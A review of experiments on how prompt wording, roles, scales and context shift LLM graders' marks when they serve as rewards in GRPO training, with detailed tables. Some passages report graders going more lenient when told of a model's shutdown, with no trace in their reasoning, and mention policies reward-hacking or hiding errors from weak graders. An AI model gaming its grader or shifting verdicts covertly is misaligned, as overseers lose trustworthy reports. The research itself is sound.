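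The preamble can also shift a grader's marks a lot while barely changing its error. Habibullah and colleagues call Qwen3-235B indifferent to the preamble, and its error on the machine learning exam hardly changed, from 5.40 to 5.18. But its average mark fell by about 7 points, from 3.73 above the humans' to 3.39 below. Gemma-3-27B counts as one of the seven improvements because its error fell from 8.33 to 7.61, but its average mark went from almost 7 points above the humans' to more than 6 below. Anyone using the marks as rewards with a fixed pass mark would get a very different grader by adding the preamble.

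Closed models' marks also changed with the role, in a more orderly way. Each figure below is how many points higher the grader's marks were than the humans', on average. A dash means the team made no run.

| Grader | Vision: strict | Vision: neutral | Vision: lenient | ML: strict | ML: neutral | ML: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −5.02 | −3.24 | – | – | −2.64 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.09 | −0.82 | +0.82 | −1.00 | +1.18 | +3.46 |
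| Gemini Flash-Lite | −5.44 | −1.78 | +4.01 | −7.83 | +5.98 | +17.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | −6.81 | −4.45 | +1.00 | −3.61 | −1.95 | +7.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | −4.25 | −1.65 | +1.13 | −1.38 | +1.23 | +5.83 |

The strict preamble always lowered the average mark, and the lenient one always raised it. All of these models kept grading, and only Flash-Lite, the cheapest Gemini tier, left the usable range, when told to be lenient on the machine learning exam. The lenient preamble was also the riskier one on that exam for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It nearly doubled GPT-5.4's error there, from 4.30 to 8.30, but cut the same model's error on the vision exam from 4.69 to 2.69.

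So a developer who picks a role using one set of questions can't assume it will correct the grader's bias on another. In reinforcement learning, the questions often come from many sources, and a role that offsets the grader's generosity on some could make it even harsher on others.

### Training the sensitivity away

Before turning to fine-tuning, Habibullah and colleagues tried to correct the effects of the strict preamble with more prompting, using four of the open-weight models and the first 100 students. In one attempt, they split each question into its rubric tasks and called the grader separately for each. Only GLM-4-32B recovered, though its error was still more than twice its neutral level. Llama-3.1-8B gave zero on every task, as it had on every question.

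The other attempt had the model grade each answer once under the strict preamble and once under the neutral role, then settle the differences in a third call with the neutral role. Errors returned to roughly their neutral levels, but a developer could get the same result with one call instead of three by deleting the preamble.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The team trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, for each of five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The training data were about 3,900 answers from both exams, each with the average of the two human marks as the target. On students held out from training, the errors fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 on the vision exam and between 3.29 and 3.53 on the machine learning exam. The human baselines for those students were 2.83 and 5.19.

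After fine-tuning, the harsh preambles had almost no effect. Before it, the strict preamble raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's error on the vision exam from 4.06 to 23.81. Afterwards, the error was 1.89 without the preamble and 1.85 with it. Across all five models and both exams, none of the three harsh preambles raised the error by more than 0.32. The lenient preamble still had some effect on one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, raising its error on the machine learning exam from 3.45 to 5.26.

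The tuning also helped with a rubric the grader hadn't been trained on. An adapter trained only on the vision exam cut the average error on the machine learning exam from 7.95 to 5.36, and one trained only on the machine learning exam cut the vision error from 5.54 to 3.57. But both exams came from one university, and students wrote all the answers. A policy in training can drift towards answers unlike any in that data, and the experiment doesn't test how the tuned graders would handle them. The method also needs human marks, and many developers use a language model to avoid collecting them. After tuning, someone who wants stricter marking could no longer get it by rewording the preamble.

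### Six roles for small graders

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested roles on small graders with a much simpler job. The grader sees a question, the correct answer and a student's solution, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Two language models acted as the students, producing 64,824 solutions to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. A program determined the true verdicts by comparing the students' final answers with the correct ones.

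Five grader models with 4 to 14 billion parameters graded under six roles: strict, lenient, industry, logic, safety and helpfulness. The lenient role is a supportive teacher who gives partial credit and doesn't penalise minor errors heavily. The strict role is a critical academic reviewer who penalises missing steps and lowers the score when uncertain. Each grader ran in two modes. One limited it to 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and the other allowed up to 8,192 tokens so that it could reason first. The table gives accuracy in percent.

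| Grader | Mode | No role | Strict | Lenient | Lowest to highest of six roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Short | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 | 76.59 to 87.08 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Long | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 | 78.34 to 84.49 |
| Phi-4-mini | Short | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 | 86.69 to 87.75 |
| Phi-4-mini | Long | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 | 75.70 to 87.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | Short | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 | 88.35 to 89.74 |
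| Qwen3-4B | Long | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 | 87.71 to 88.01 |
| Phi-4 | Short | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 | 89.33 to 89.88 |
| Phi-4 | Long | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 | 85.90 to 87.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Short | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 | 89.32 to 89.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | Long | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 | 87.75 to 88.24 |

The lenient role lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's score by 10.20 points in the short mode. According to Laddha and colleagues, the model began to accept wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning, as if it were judging whether the attempt was reasonable. The strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 11.91 points in the long mode, where the model abandoned correct verdicts as it reasoned and rejected right answers. The same role lowered its score by only 1.36 points in the short mode, which left no room to reconsider.

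Laddha and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning gives a role more text to influence. Consistent with that, both Phi models varied more across roles when they reasoned at length, and Qwen3-14B varied slightly more, but LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B varied less.

The paper's main finding is that roles have little effect on top graders, whose accuracy varies by at most 0.55 points between roles. That figure covers Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B in the short mode; in the long mode, Phi-4's spread is 1.36 points. The spread also excludes the run with no role, so it can understate the effect of adding one. All six roles made Qwen3-4B more accurate in the short mode, by up to 2.18 points, but the spread between roles was only 1.39 points.

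Laddha and colleagues think the best graders have a stable internal standard of correctness, but the task makes that hard to establish because the prompt supplies the correct answer and tells the grader to look only at the final answer. Often the grader just has to check whether two numbers or two letters match, so a role has very little to influence. The roles also clash with the task, since a supportive teacher can't give partial credit when the only verdicts are correct and incorrect. A grader whose accuracy holds steady may be following the specific grading instructions over the more general role, which is useful but doesn't show how it would grade an essay or a proof. A role could also change the marks without changing accuracy, by making the grader accept more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones in equal numbers.

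The exam results give a reason for doubt. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are far stronger than Phi-4 and had a model solution to compare against, but their average marks still moved in the expected direction under every strict and lenient preamble. Marking code for partial credit leaves much more room for judgement than matching final answers. However, the preambles contained more than a role line. The strict one included the credit rules, and the researchers didn't test its role line separately on closed models. So a strong grader probably won't change a clear-cut verdict because of a role, but it's unclear how far a role line alone would shift its marks on open-ended work.

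### Three effects of the word "strict"

"Strict" instructions produced at least three different effects in these experiments, and they would matter in different ways if the marks became rewards.

In a **shift in calibration**, the grader marks lower but still recognises better answers about as well as before. Gemini Flash-Lite comes close to this on the vision exam. The strict preamble cut its average mark by 3.66 points, while the rank correlation between its totals and the humans' fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean both put the students in the same order.) On the second question alone, though, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.59. If marks fall by the same amount across a group, GRPO cancels the change, unless the marks reach the end of the scale or are compared with a fixed pass mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, similarly found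 that graders' severity mattered wherever people used the scores as absolute values, but it couldn't show that severity changed which graders came out best.

A prompt can **change the criterion**, so that the grader rewards something else. The ban on partial credit does this by design, since a program that does nine tasks well and crashes on the tenth may drop below one that does three simple tasks and runs. The lenient role had the opposite effect on LLaMA-3.1-8B, which accepted decent attempts as good enough. Graders can also change the criterion without being given a role. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes graders adding requirements that aren't in the rubric, such as particular wording. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory when it checked coding work, but was more permissive with research reports. GRPO doesn't cancel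 out a changed criterion, because the change affects which answers in a group score above average. Developers sometimes want this, as when they use a strict prompt to make the grader fail any proof with a gap.

When grading breaks down, the marks carry little information about the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gives everyone zero, a policy would learn nothing from the rewards, but this failure is easy to notice. A partial breakdown could do more harm. Under the strict preamble, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gave a total of zero to 88% of the vision students, and its marks had a correlation of only 0.25 with the humans' marks. If it gave zero to the same share of a policy's answers, about seven in eight groups of sixteen would still contain at least one mark above zero. Because GRPO magnifies a lone mark above zero, training would push hard towards answers that had avoided a zero for reasons only loosely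 related to their quality.

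## Does the phrasing of the question change the verdict?

Changing the wording of a grader prompt often changes the verdicts, even if the role line stays the same. Researchers have reversed the question, mentioned an earlier score, asked for an explanation, described what was at stake and changed the marking scale, all without altering the answers. Where they could compare answers, the verdicts on some usually shifted more than on others, so GRPO wouldn't cancel the change as it cancels a uniform shift. Most of these experiments tested only the grader. Two also trained policies, and their results conflict on how fine a marking scale should be.

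### Asking the opposite question

A grader could check the first criterion of the ship rubric by asking "Does the answer mention the weight of the water pushed aside?" or "Does the answer fail to mention it?" A consistent grader would say yes to one and no to the other. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models for this consistency. The models judged every item under both wordings: 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 1,000 comments for toxicity, 1,000 sentences for grammar, and 300 chatbot replies for whether they gave real help with a forbidden goal.

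The table shows how often some of the models gave contradictory answers, averaged over the four tasks. The lean is positive if a model tends to answer yes under either wording and negative if it tends to answer no.

| Grader | Contradictory verdicts (%) | Lean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.77 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.00 | +2.19 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 7.89 | +2.41 |
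| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 23.69 | +2.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.42 | −3.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.51 | −18.22 |

All four OpenAI models leaned towards no, all four LLaMA models leaned towards yes, and the Qwen models were mixed. Larger models were usually more consistent, but Qwen2.5-14B gave contradictory answers on 70.9% of the toxicity items, against 5.7% for the 7B version. The contradiction rate also varied by task, averaging about 25% on truthfulness and forbidden goals and about 17% on toxicity and grammar.

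Many rubrics list both merits and faults. A grader that tends to say yes would credit too many merits and also find too many faults, so a bias toward one answer doesn't simply make a grader lenient or harsh.

For most models, the lean is small compared with the rate of contradictions. LLaMA-3.1-8B contradicted itself on almost a quarter of the items but leaned by only about two points, because its errors mostly offset each other. A developer who compared average scores under the two wordings might see little difference, even though many individual verdicts had changed.

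### Showing the grader an earlier score

When a policy revises an answer, the software may pass the earlier score along to the grader. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what this does. They used 20 tasks in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, with one fixed answer to each. Eight models marked every answer from 0 to 5 in three conditions:

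- with no extra information
- with a note that the answer was a revision
- with a revision note, an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the answer.

Compared with no note, the full note lowered the average mark by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1. It lowered Llama-3.3-70B's by only 0.03, and the effect on Llama-3.1-8B was indistinguishable from zero. Near the pass mark, even a modest drop can turn a pass into a fail. The share of passes fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

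The presence of an earlier score may matter more than its value. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full note. The model was almost equally likely to write a 4 instead of a 5 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, though, higher earlier scores led to higher marks. The attempt number appears only in the full note, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the score.

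Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two simple countermeasures with GPT-4.1 on that summary, but neither reduced the 0.43 drop in the mark caused by the full note. Asking the model to analyze each criterion first increased the drop to 0.63. With a warning to disregard earlier scores and revision notes, the drop was 0.46. The warning did stop the value of the earlier score from affecting the mark, but marks were still lower with a note than without one.

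The warning worked better in a second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 judged whether marketing messages complied with the rules. On 219 messages, showing the model a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the label. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave such information out.

The experiment had only one answer per task, so it can't show whether scores for different answers to the same question would all drop by the same amount. The average drop did vary by type of task, from 0.05 in code review to 0.34 on factual questions, but GRPO compares answers only within a question. The danger is clearer if the answers in a group carry different notes, because a revision with a low earlier score in its note could score lower than an equally good first attempt with no note.

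### Asking for explanations and fixes

Developers often ask a grader to explain its verdict, hoping it will look more carefully. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that this can make a grader reject much more correct work. They collected over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked five models whether the code met the requirement. The shortest prompt asked for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third for an explanation and a corrected program. This is the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three task sets.

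| Grader | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |

On MBPP, another of the sets, the share of correct code that GPT-4o rejected rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. When the prompt asked only for an explanation, Mistral instead rejected less correct code and accepted more buggy code.

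All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so the request itself must have changed the verdict before the model wrote any explanation. The longest prompt asked for reasons and a fix only if the verdict was no, which may have implied that the code contained an error. This wording can't be the whole cause, since a plain request for an explanation had already more than doubled GPT-4o's rejections. Jin and Chen classified 48% of the models' reasons for rejecting correct code as broad claims of faulty logic and 14% as requirements that the task didn't contain.

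Almost all the extra rejections were of correct programs, because GPT-4o was already rejecting nearly all the buggy ones. On HumanEval, it accepted 2.4% of buggy programs with the shortest prompt and none with the longest. J, the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and buggy programs, fell from 0.71 to 0.27, which would slow a policy's learning even if the grader's mistakes were random.

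Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained policies on marks with and without explanations. The policies were two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The grader marked each criterion true or false, giving this verdict alone, after a critique, or before one. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the trained policies. Two policies, two training graders and four tests gave 16 comparisons.

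The verdict followed by a critique gave the best score, or tied for it, in 12 of them. Its advantage was clearest with the weaker training grader, Qwen2.5-3B. On one science test, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 0.302 when the critique came first and 0.346 when it came second. The policy scored 0.340 with the verdict alone, so most of the gain came from not writing the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. With the stronger training grader, GPT-OSS-20B, the differences were mostly small.

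The policy trained with a critique after the verdict scored higher than the one trained with a verdict alone in 12 of the 16 comparisons, so these results don't show the damage that Jin and Chen's might suggest. The graders and tasks differed from Jin and Chen's, and checking one criterion at a time leaves less room to invent requirements than reviewing a whole program.

### Telling the grader what is at stake

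In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a short note to the grader's prompt about what would happen to the model that wrote the response. Low scores would lead to retraining in one version and permanent shutdown in another, while in a third, high scores would lead to release to millions of users. Three graders labelled the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with each note and without any. The responses included clearly safe answers, refusals, subtly flawed answers and openly harmful ones.

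The notes tended to make the graders more lenient. In the paper's leading example, DeepSeek-R1-32B labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses in one set as unsafe without a note and 23.3% with the note about release. Gupta and colleagues had expected that note to make graders stricter.

The overall effect is weaker than this example suggests. The paper reports that the share labelled unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two safety sets, but its detailed results give average drops of 0.3 to 2.6. In those results, the share fell in 46 of the 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The prompt without a note also didn't mention a safety evaluation, so some of the effect may come from having a note at all rather than from the stakes.

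Gupta and colleagues also ran a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for references to the stakes and found none in 4,560 judgments. Such a search can miss indirect references, but a developer who skimmed the reasoning would probably not have noticed the shift.

The notes changed verdicts on subtly flawed responses most, and shifted verdicts on some types of response in opposite directions. On a set of ordinary questions, the shutdown note lowered the share of flawed answers that DeepSeek-V3 labelled unsafe from 73.8% to 67.5%, but raised the share of refusals it labelled unsafe from 55.0% to 66.3%. If a group contained both kinds of response, a note like this could push training away from refusals and towards flawed answers.

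### A reply or a side-by-side comparison

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same two answers depending on how they are presented. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model a conflicting answer, with reasoning, written by another model. In one condition, the conflicting answer appeared as a user's reply. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and was asked to choose the more accurate one.

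On average, the models switched to the conflicting answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a reply and 43.6% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side. Llama-3.3-70B switched 86.0% of the time with a reply and 56.5% with a comparison, while GPT-4.1 switched 36.2% and 26.5% of the time. Only GPT-4o mini switched more often in the side-by-side comparison.

The reply format made models give up right answers 45% of the time instead of 31%, and wrong answers 66% of the time instead of 56%. Confident phrasing had an even larger effect. A reply that said only "The answer should be" followed by a letter succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a formal request to assess the same bare answer.

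The shift favours whichever answer arrives as the reply, so it doesn't affect all answers equally. If a grader solves a problem itself and then receives each of the policy's answers as a user's message, only answers that contradict the grader's own solution would get a boost. Among those, the more assertive ones might get a larger boost.

### The number of points on the scale

Giving a grader a longer scale can change the order in which it ranks answers. If the grader only stretched its marks to fit the new scale, GRPO would cancel the change. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) had graders rate how well replies fitted a character's personality. They measured how often a fitting reply got a higher mark than one that didn't fit, counting ties as half. That share changed noticeably when they moved from a 5-point scale to a 7-point one, across several test sets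 and families of grader. Stretching the marks can't produce such a change, though some of it could come from the longer scale breaking ties.

The effect seems to depend on the task. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common range. On a measure where 1 means identical scores, agreement between the three scales averaged about 0.95 for judging toxicity and 0.74 for open-ended answers. The 0 to 5 scale agreed best with human raters overall (0.853, against 0.840 for 0 to 100 and 0.805 for 0 to 10), but 0 to 10 did better on the open-ended answers. The measure penalises uniform shifts in scores as well as changes in order, so it overstates the differences that would matter for GRPO.

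A rubric doesn't seem to stop phrasing from changing the verdict. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by an average of about a tenth of the scale's length, and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale. Adding a detailed rubric didn't reduce these shifts. Toxicity scores were the most sensitive, particularly to whether the scale included negative numbers. However, the models were rating texts, not marking answers to questions.

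A true-or-false mark can't show how far an answer is above or below the passing threshold. For this reason, *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) recommends at least three grades per criterion, such as fully, partly and not met. Cole constructed 14 distortions of a grader's underlying scores that left every pass-or-fail verdict unchanged but were detectable with three grades.

The two training experiments gave conflicting results on whether finer marks help. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false marks with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Ratings produced fewer ties within groups and the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the training grader, ratings produced the better policy in 7 of 8 comparisons, even though they made that grader's verdicts less accurate. With the weaker grader, they did so in only 3 of 8.

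In *CoRPO* (2025), by contrast, a coarser scale worked much better. Replacing a 0-to-10 scale with one that allowed only −2, −1, 1 and 2 raised the trained model's average score over 16 attempts from 0.37 to 0.56 on tasks like those in training. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. The shorter scale also had negative numbers and no middle mark, so the number of points may not be the only cause.

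Both results are plausible. A finer scale separates answers that would otherwise tie, but it also lets a grader make small distinctions that may be mostly noise, and GRPO can magnify that noise. Which effect is larger probably depends on how reliably the grader can tell a 6 from a 7.

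## Do lenient graders let flawed reasoning through, and do models learn it?

Graders often give credit for flawed reasoning, especially when they have no marking scheme. Policies trained only on right answers produce many unsound solutions, and in one experiment a rubric that penalised unsound steps made the worst kind much rarer. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where experts can point to the faulty line in a proof and mostly agree on how many marks to deduct for it. A lenient role led one of Laddha and colleagues' small graders to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning, even though its prompt included the correct answer. A proof has no answer key, so the grader has to judge whether each step holds.

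### Five prompts for marking proofs

Qu and colleagues, who trained the small proof-writing model QED-Nano, tested five grader prompts on 438 human-marked proofs of 22 problems. They used GPT-OSS-20B as the grader for all five prompts, each of which included a 7-point marking scheme. The errors are in points, again measured relative to each grader's average for the problem.

| Prompt | Error | Typical instruction |
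|---|---|---|
| ProofBench Strict | 1.21 | "You must follow this scheme when assigning points" |
| GIMO | 1.36 | Report every issue, as a "Critical Error" or a "Justification Gap" |
| ProofBench | 1.43 | Treat the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script" |
| Simple | 1.56 | Match the proof to the scheme's checkpoints, with little other guidance |
| OPC | 1.57 | "Be very careful and strict" |

The two ProofBench prompts share most of their text, and both let the grader give equivalent credit for a valid alternative method. The strict version drops a line that protects proofs with reordered steps or different lemmas, and it changes "do not auto-penalize" for a skipped rubric step to "auto-penalize". So the best prompt was strict about following the scheme, while the prompt with the sternest tone did worst. This fits the exam results, where the credit rules mattered more than the adjective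 in the prompt. But the prompts differ in many ways, and with one grader and 22 problems, gaps as small as 1.56 versus 1.57 aren't meaningful.

Because this measure ignores uniform shifts, the test can't show which prompt was the most lenient.

Qu and colleagues then added a reference proof to the strict prompt and tested it on problems from their training set. The error rose by 0.07 points with GPT-OSS-20B and by 0.08 with GPT-OSS-120B, so they left the reference proof out.

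They used the strict prompt for reinforcement learning, after their model had learned from about 7,500 proofs by a much larger model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench, a set of competition proofs, and from 57.5% to 67.5% on questions with a final answer. On IMO-ProofBench, another set of proofs, the score barely rose, from 39.5% to 40.0%.

Qu and colleagues report no training run with any of the other four prompts. Their run shows that a policy can improve under the strict prompt, but not that it would have learned less, or picked up worse habits, under a looser one.

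An experienced evaluator on the team also read a sample of the trained model's proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. The evaluator mostly agreed with the automatic marks, which were occasionally a little generous. Those marks came from Gemini 3 Pro, the grader for the final tests, so the check doesn't directly show whether the model had learned to exploit the weaker grader used in training.

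### What a marking scheme and a reference proof add

The ProofBench prompts come from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025). Experts marked 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale of 0 to 7. The paper then tests six graders with a marking scheme, a reference proof, both or neither. Each cell gives the average error in points, followed by the bias, which is positive if the grader was too generous.

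| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
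| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Every grader was too generous without a marking scheme or a reference proof. The marking scheme removed most of the excess. A reference proof alone helped less, and hardly at all with DeepSeek-R1.

Adding a reference proof to the scheme raised the average mark of all six graders. This helped o3, which had been a little harsh, but increased the errors of the other five, much as Qu and colleagues found with their graders. Neither team tested why. Perhaps a grader that has just read a complete proof fills in the steps missing from the proof it is marking.

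The over-marking was also uneven. On weak proofs, worth 0 to 2 points, o3 with neither aid was 1.7 points too generous on average. On strong proofs, worth 5 to 7, it gave about 0.8 points less than o3 with both aids. Ma and colleagues think a grader without these aids struggles to judge how much of a proof is complete. A page of correct algebra can look like half a proof if nothing in the prompt shows that the hard part is missing.

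Suppose two proofs deserve 1 and 6. If o3's marks shifted by these averages, the proofs would get 2.7 and 5.2, half the original gap. Standard GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so it would undo the halving if every gap shrank equally, but it would also magnify the grader's random errors. Some graders also rank the proofs poorly. DeepSeek-R1's rank correlation with the experts within each problem fell from 0.43 with both aids to 0.10 with neither.

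Ma and colleagues also varied the instructions while giving the grader both aids. Compared with a flexible prompt, a strict one lowered the average marks given by o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This reduced the errors of o4-mini and Gemini, because they had been too generous, but increased o3's. Rank correlation fell for all three models, from 0.53 to 0.48 for Gemini.

A strict prompt can bring the average mark closer to the experts' while making the grader slightly worse at telling which proof is better, which is a concern for GRPO. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, however, the strict prompt had the lowest error even after they removed the averages. They used a different grader, and their measure includes the size of the gaps between proofs as well as their order. It isn't clear which result would hold for another grader.

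Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which their best grader's marks differed from the experts'. The grader gave too much credit to proofs that mirrored the rubric's structure or used sophisticated techniques around a false central claim. It also treated fatal errors as small gaps in justification.

### Planted errors

Researchers can't easily control which flaws appear in proofs written by models. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted the flaws themselves, starting from correct proofs of the six problems in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each new proof, they picked a target mark at random, then inserted flaws, such as a lemma applied without justification, that would reduce the proof to that mark under the marking scheme.

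Two experts marked the 48 resulting proofs independently. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements most, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

None of the 14 models tested reached an agreement score of 0.70, even with a marking scheme and a reference proof. The best score without either was 0.53. Providing both raised agreement by only 0.06 on average, and small models such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without them. These small models often failed to follow the reference proof and made things up. A marking scheme may also help less with planted errors because the proofs are otherwise nearly complete. The scheme lists what each part is worth, but the grader still has to find the broken step.

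Ospanov and colleagues also compared three prompt templates, each named after the project it comes from. All three included the marking scheme and the reference proof. Each cell gives the agreement with the experts for a single grading attempt, followed by the bias in points.

| Grader | MathArena | ProofGrader | ProofAutoGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 (−0.69) | 0.64 (−0.81) | 0.52 (−1.15) |
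| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 (+1.35) | 0.46 (+1.59) | 0.42 (+1.78) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 (+1.73) | 0.36 (+2.02) | 0.32 (+1.97) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 (+2.24) | 0.24 (+2.14) | 0.19 (+2.86) |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of template. The ProofGrader template, from Ma and colleagues' project, gave the best agreement for every model, but never beat the MathArena template by more than 0.05. The templates had no consistent effect on leniency. Switching from MathArena to ProofAutoGrader made DeepSeek-V4-Flash harsher and Kimi-K2.5 more lenient.

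Three of the four graders scored proofs more than a point too high on average. GRPO can't fully cancel this kind of leniency. The scale ends at 7, so a generous grader raises only the scores of flawed proofs, bringing them closer to those of sound ones.

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview also matter for QED-Nano, because Qu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro both as the reference grader for their own problems and as the judge in their final tests. They had found its marks consistent with human judgment. Proofs with subtle planted flaws are harder to grade than most model-written proofs, so both findings can be right. Still, a policy that learned to hide its errors well would produce proofs more like those with planted flaws.

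One remedy was Ospanov and colleagues' own method, in which the model writes a justification for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judges how fair the justifications are, with more attempts on the promising marks. Gemini's agreement rose to 0.63 and its bias fell to +0.34, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did almost no better than with the ProofGrader template. The method needs a reference proof and a marking scheme, and it calls the grader many times for every proof, which would take a lot of compute in training.

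### Which flaws earn credit?

A marking scale also determines which flaws in a policy's proofs go unpenalized. Competition graders score proofs from 0 to 7, with points for each stage of the argument. IMO-GradingBench, a collection of expert-marked proofs from Google DeepMind, has four levels: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally correct proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a severe omission.

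One of Qu and colleagues' training problems shows the difference. A sequence starts at 1, and each new term is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a fixed number c. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats in a cycle. The marks from 0 to 7 below follow their scheme. The other two columns show what the definitions of the levels suggest, not recorded marks.

| Proof | 0 to 7 | Four levels | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
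|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, but uses a standard bound on the number of divisors without proving it | 7 | Correct | 0.5 or 1 |
| Proves that the terms stay bounded, but never explains why a value must repeat | At most 5 | Almost correct | 0.5 |
| Derives the key inequality and stops | 3 | Partly correct | 0 |
| Asserts that the terms stay bounded and concludes that they repeat | 0 | Incorrect | 0 |

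The 0-to-7 scale gives credit for progress, so an unfinished proof can earn almost half the marks. Shao and colleagues' scale gives credit only for proofs that are correct or nearly correct. The four-level scale also gives credit for progress, but in coarser steps.

Suppose a policy writes these four proofs in one group. Marks of 7, 5, 3 and 0 give advantages of 1.26, 0.48, −0.29 and −1.45. On the coarser scale, marks of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so training discourages the honest half-proof as strongly as the bare assertion and no longer favours the complete proof over the one with a missing step.

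A grader with only two levels loses even more information. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and asked different graders to pick the best. The proofs chosen by a grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48 out of 7. Those chosen by their best 0-to-7 grader averaged 4.14, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have earned. The better grader also took the median of five runs, so the scale isn't the only reason for the gap. Picking a proof from a fixed set is also easier than training on the marks, because the proofs don't adapt to the grader.

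### Right answers from wrong steps

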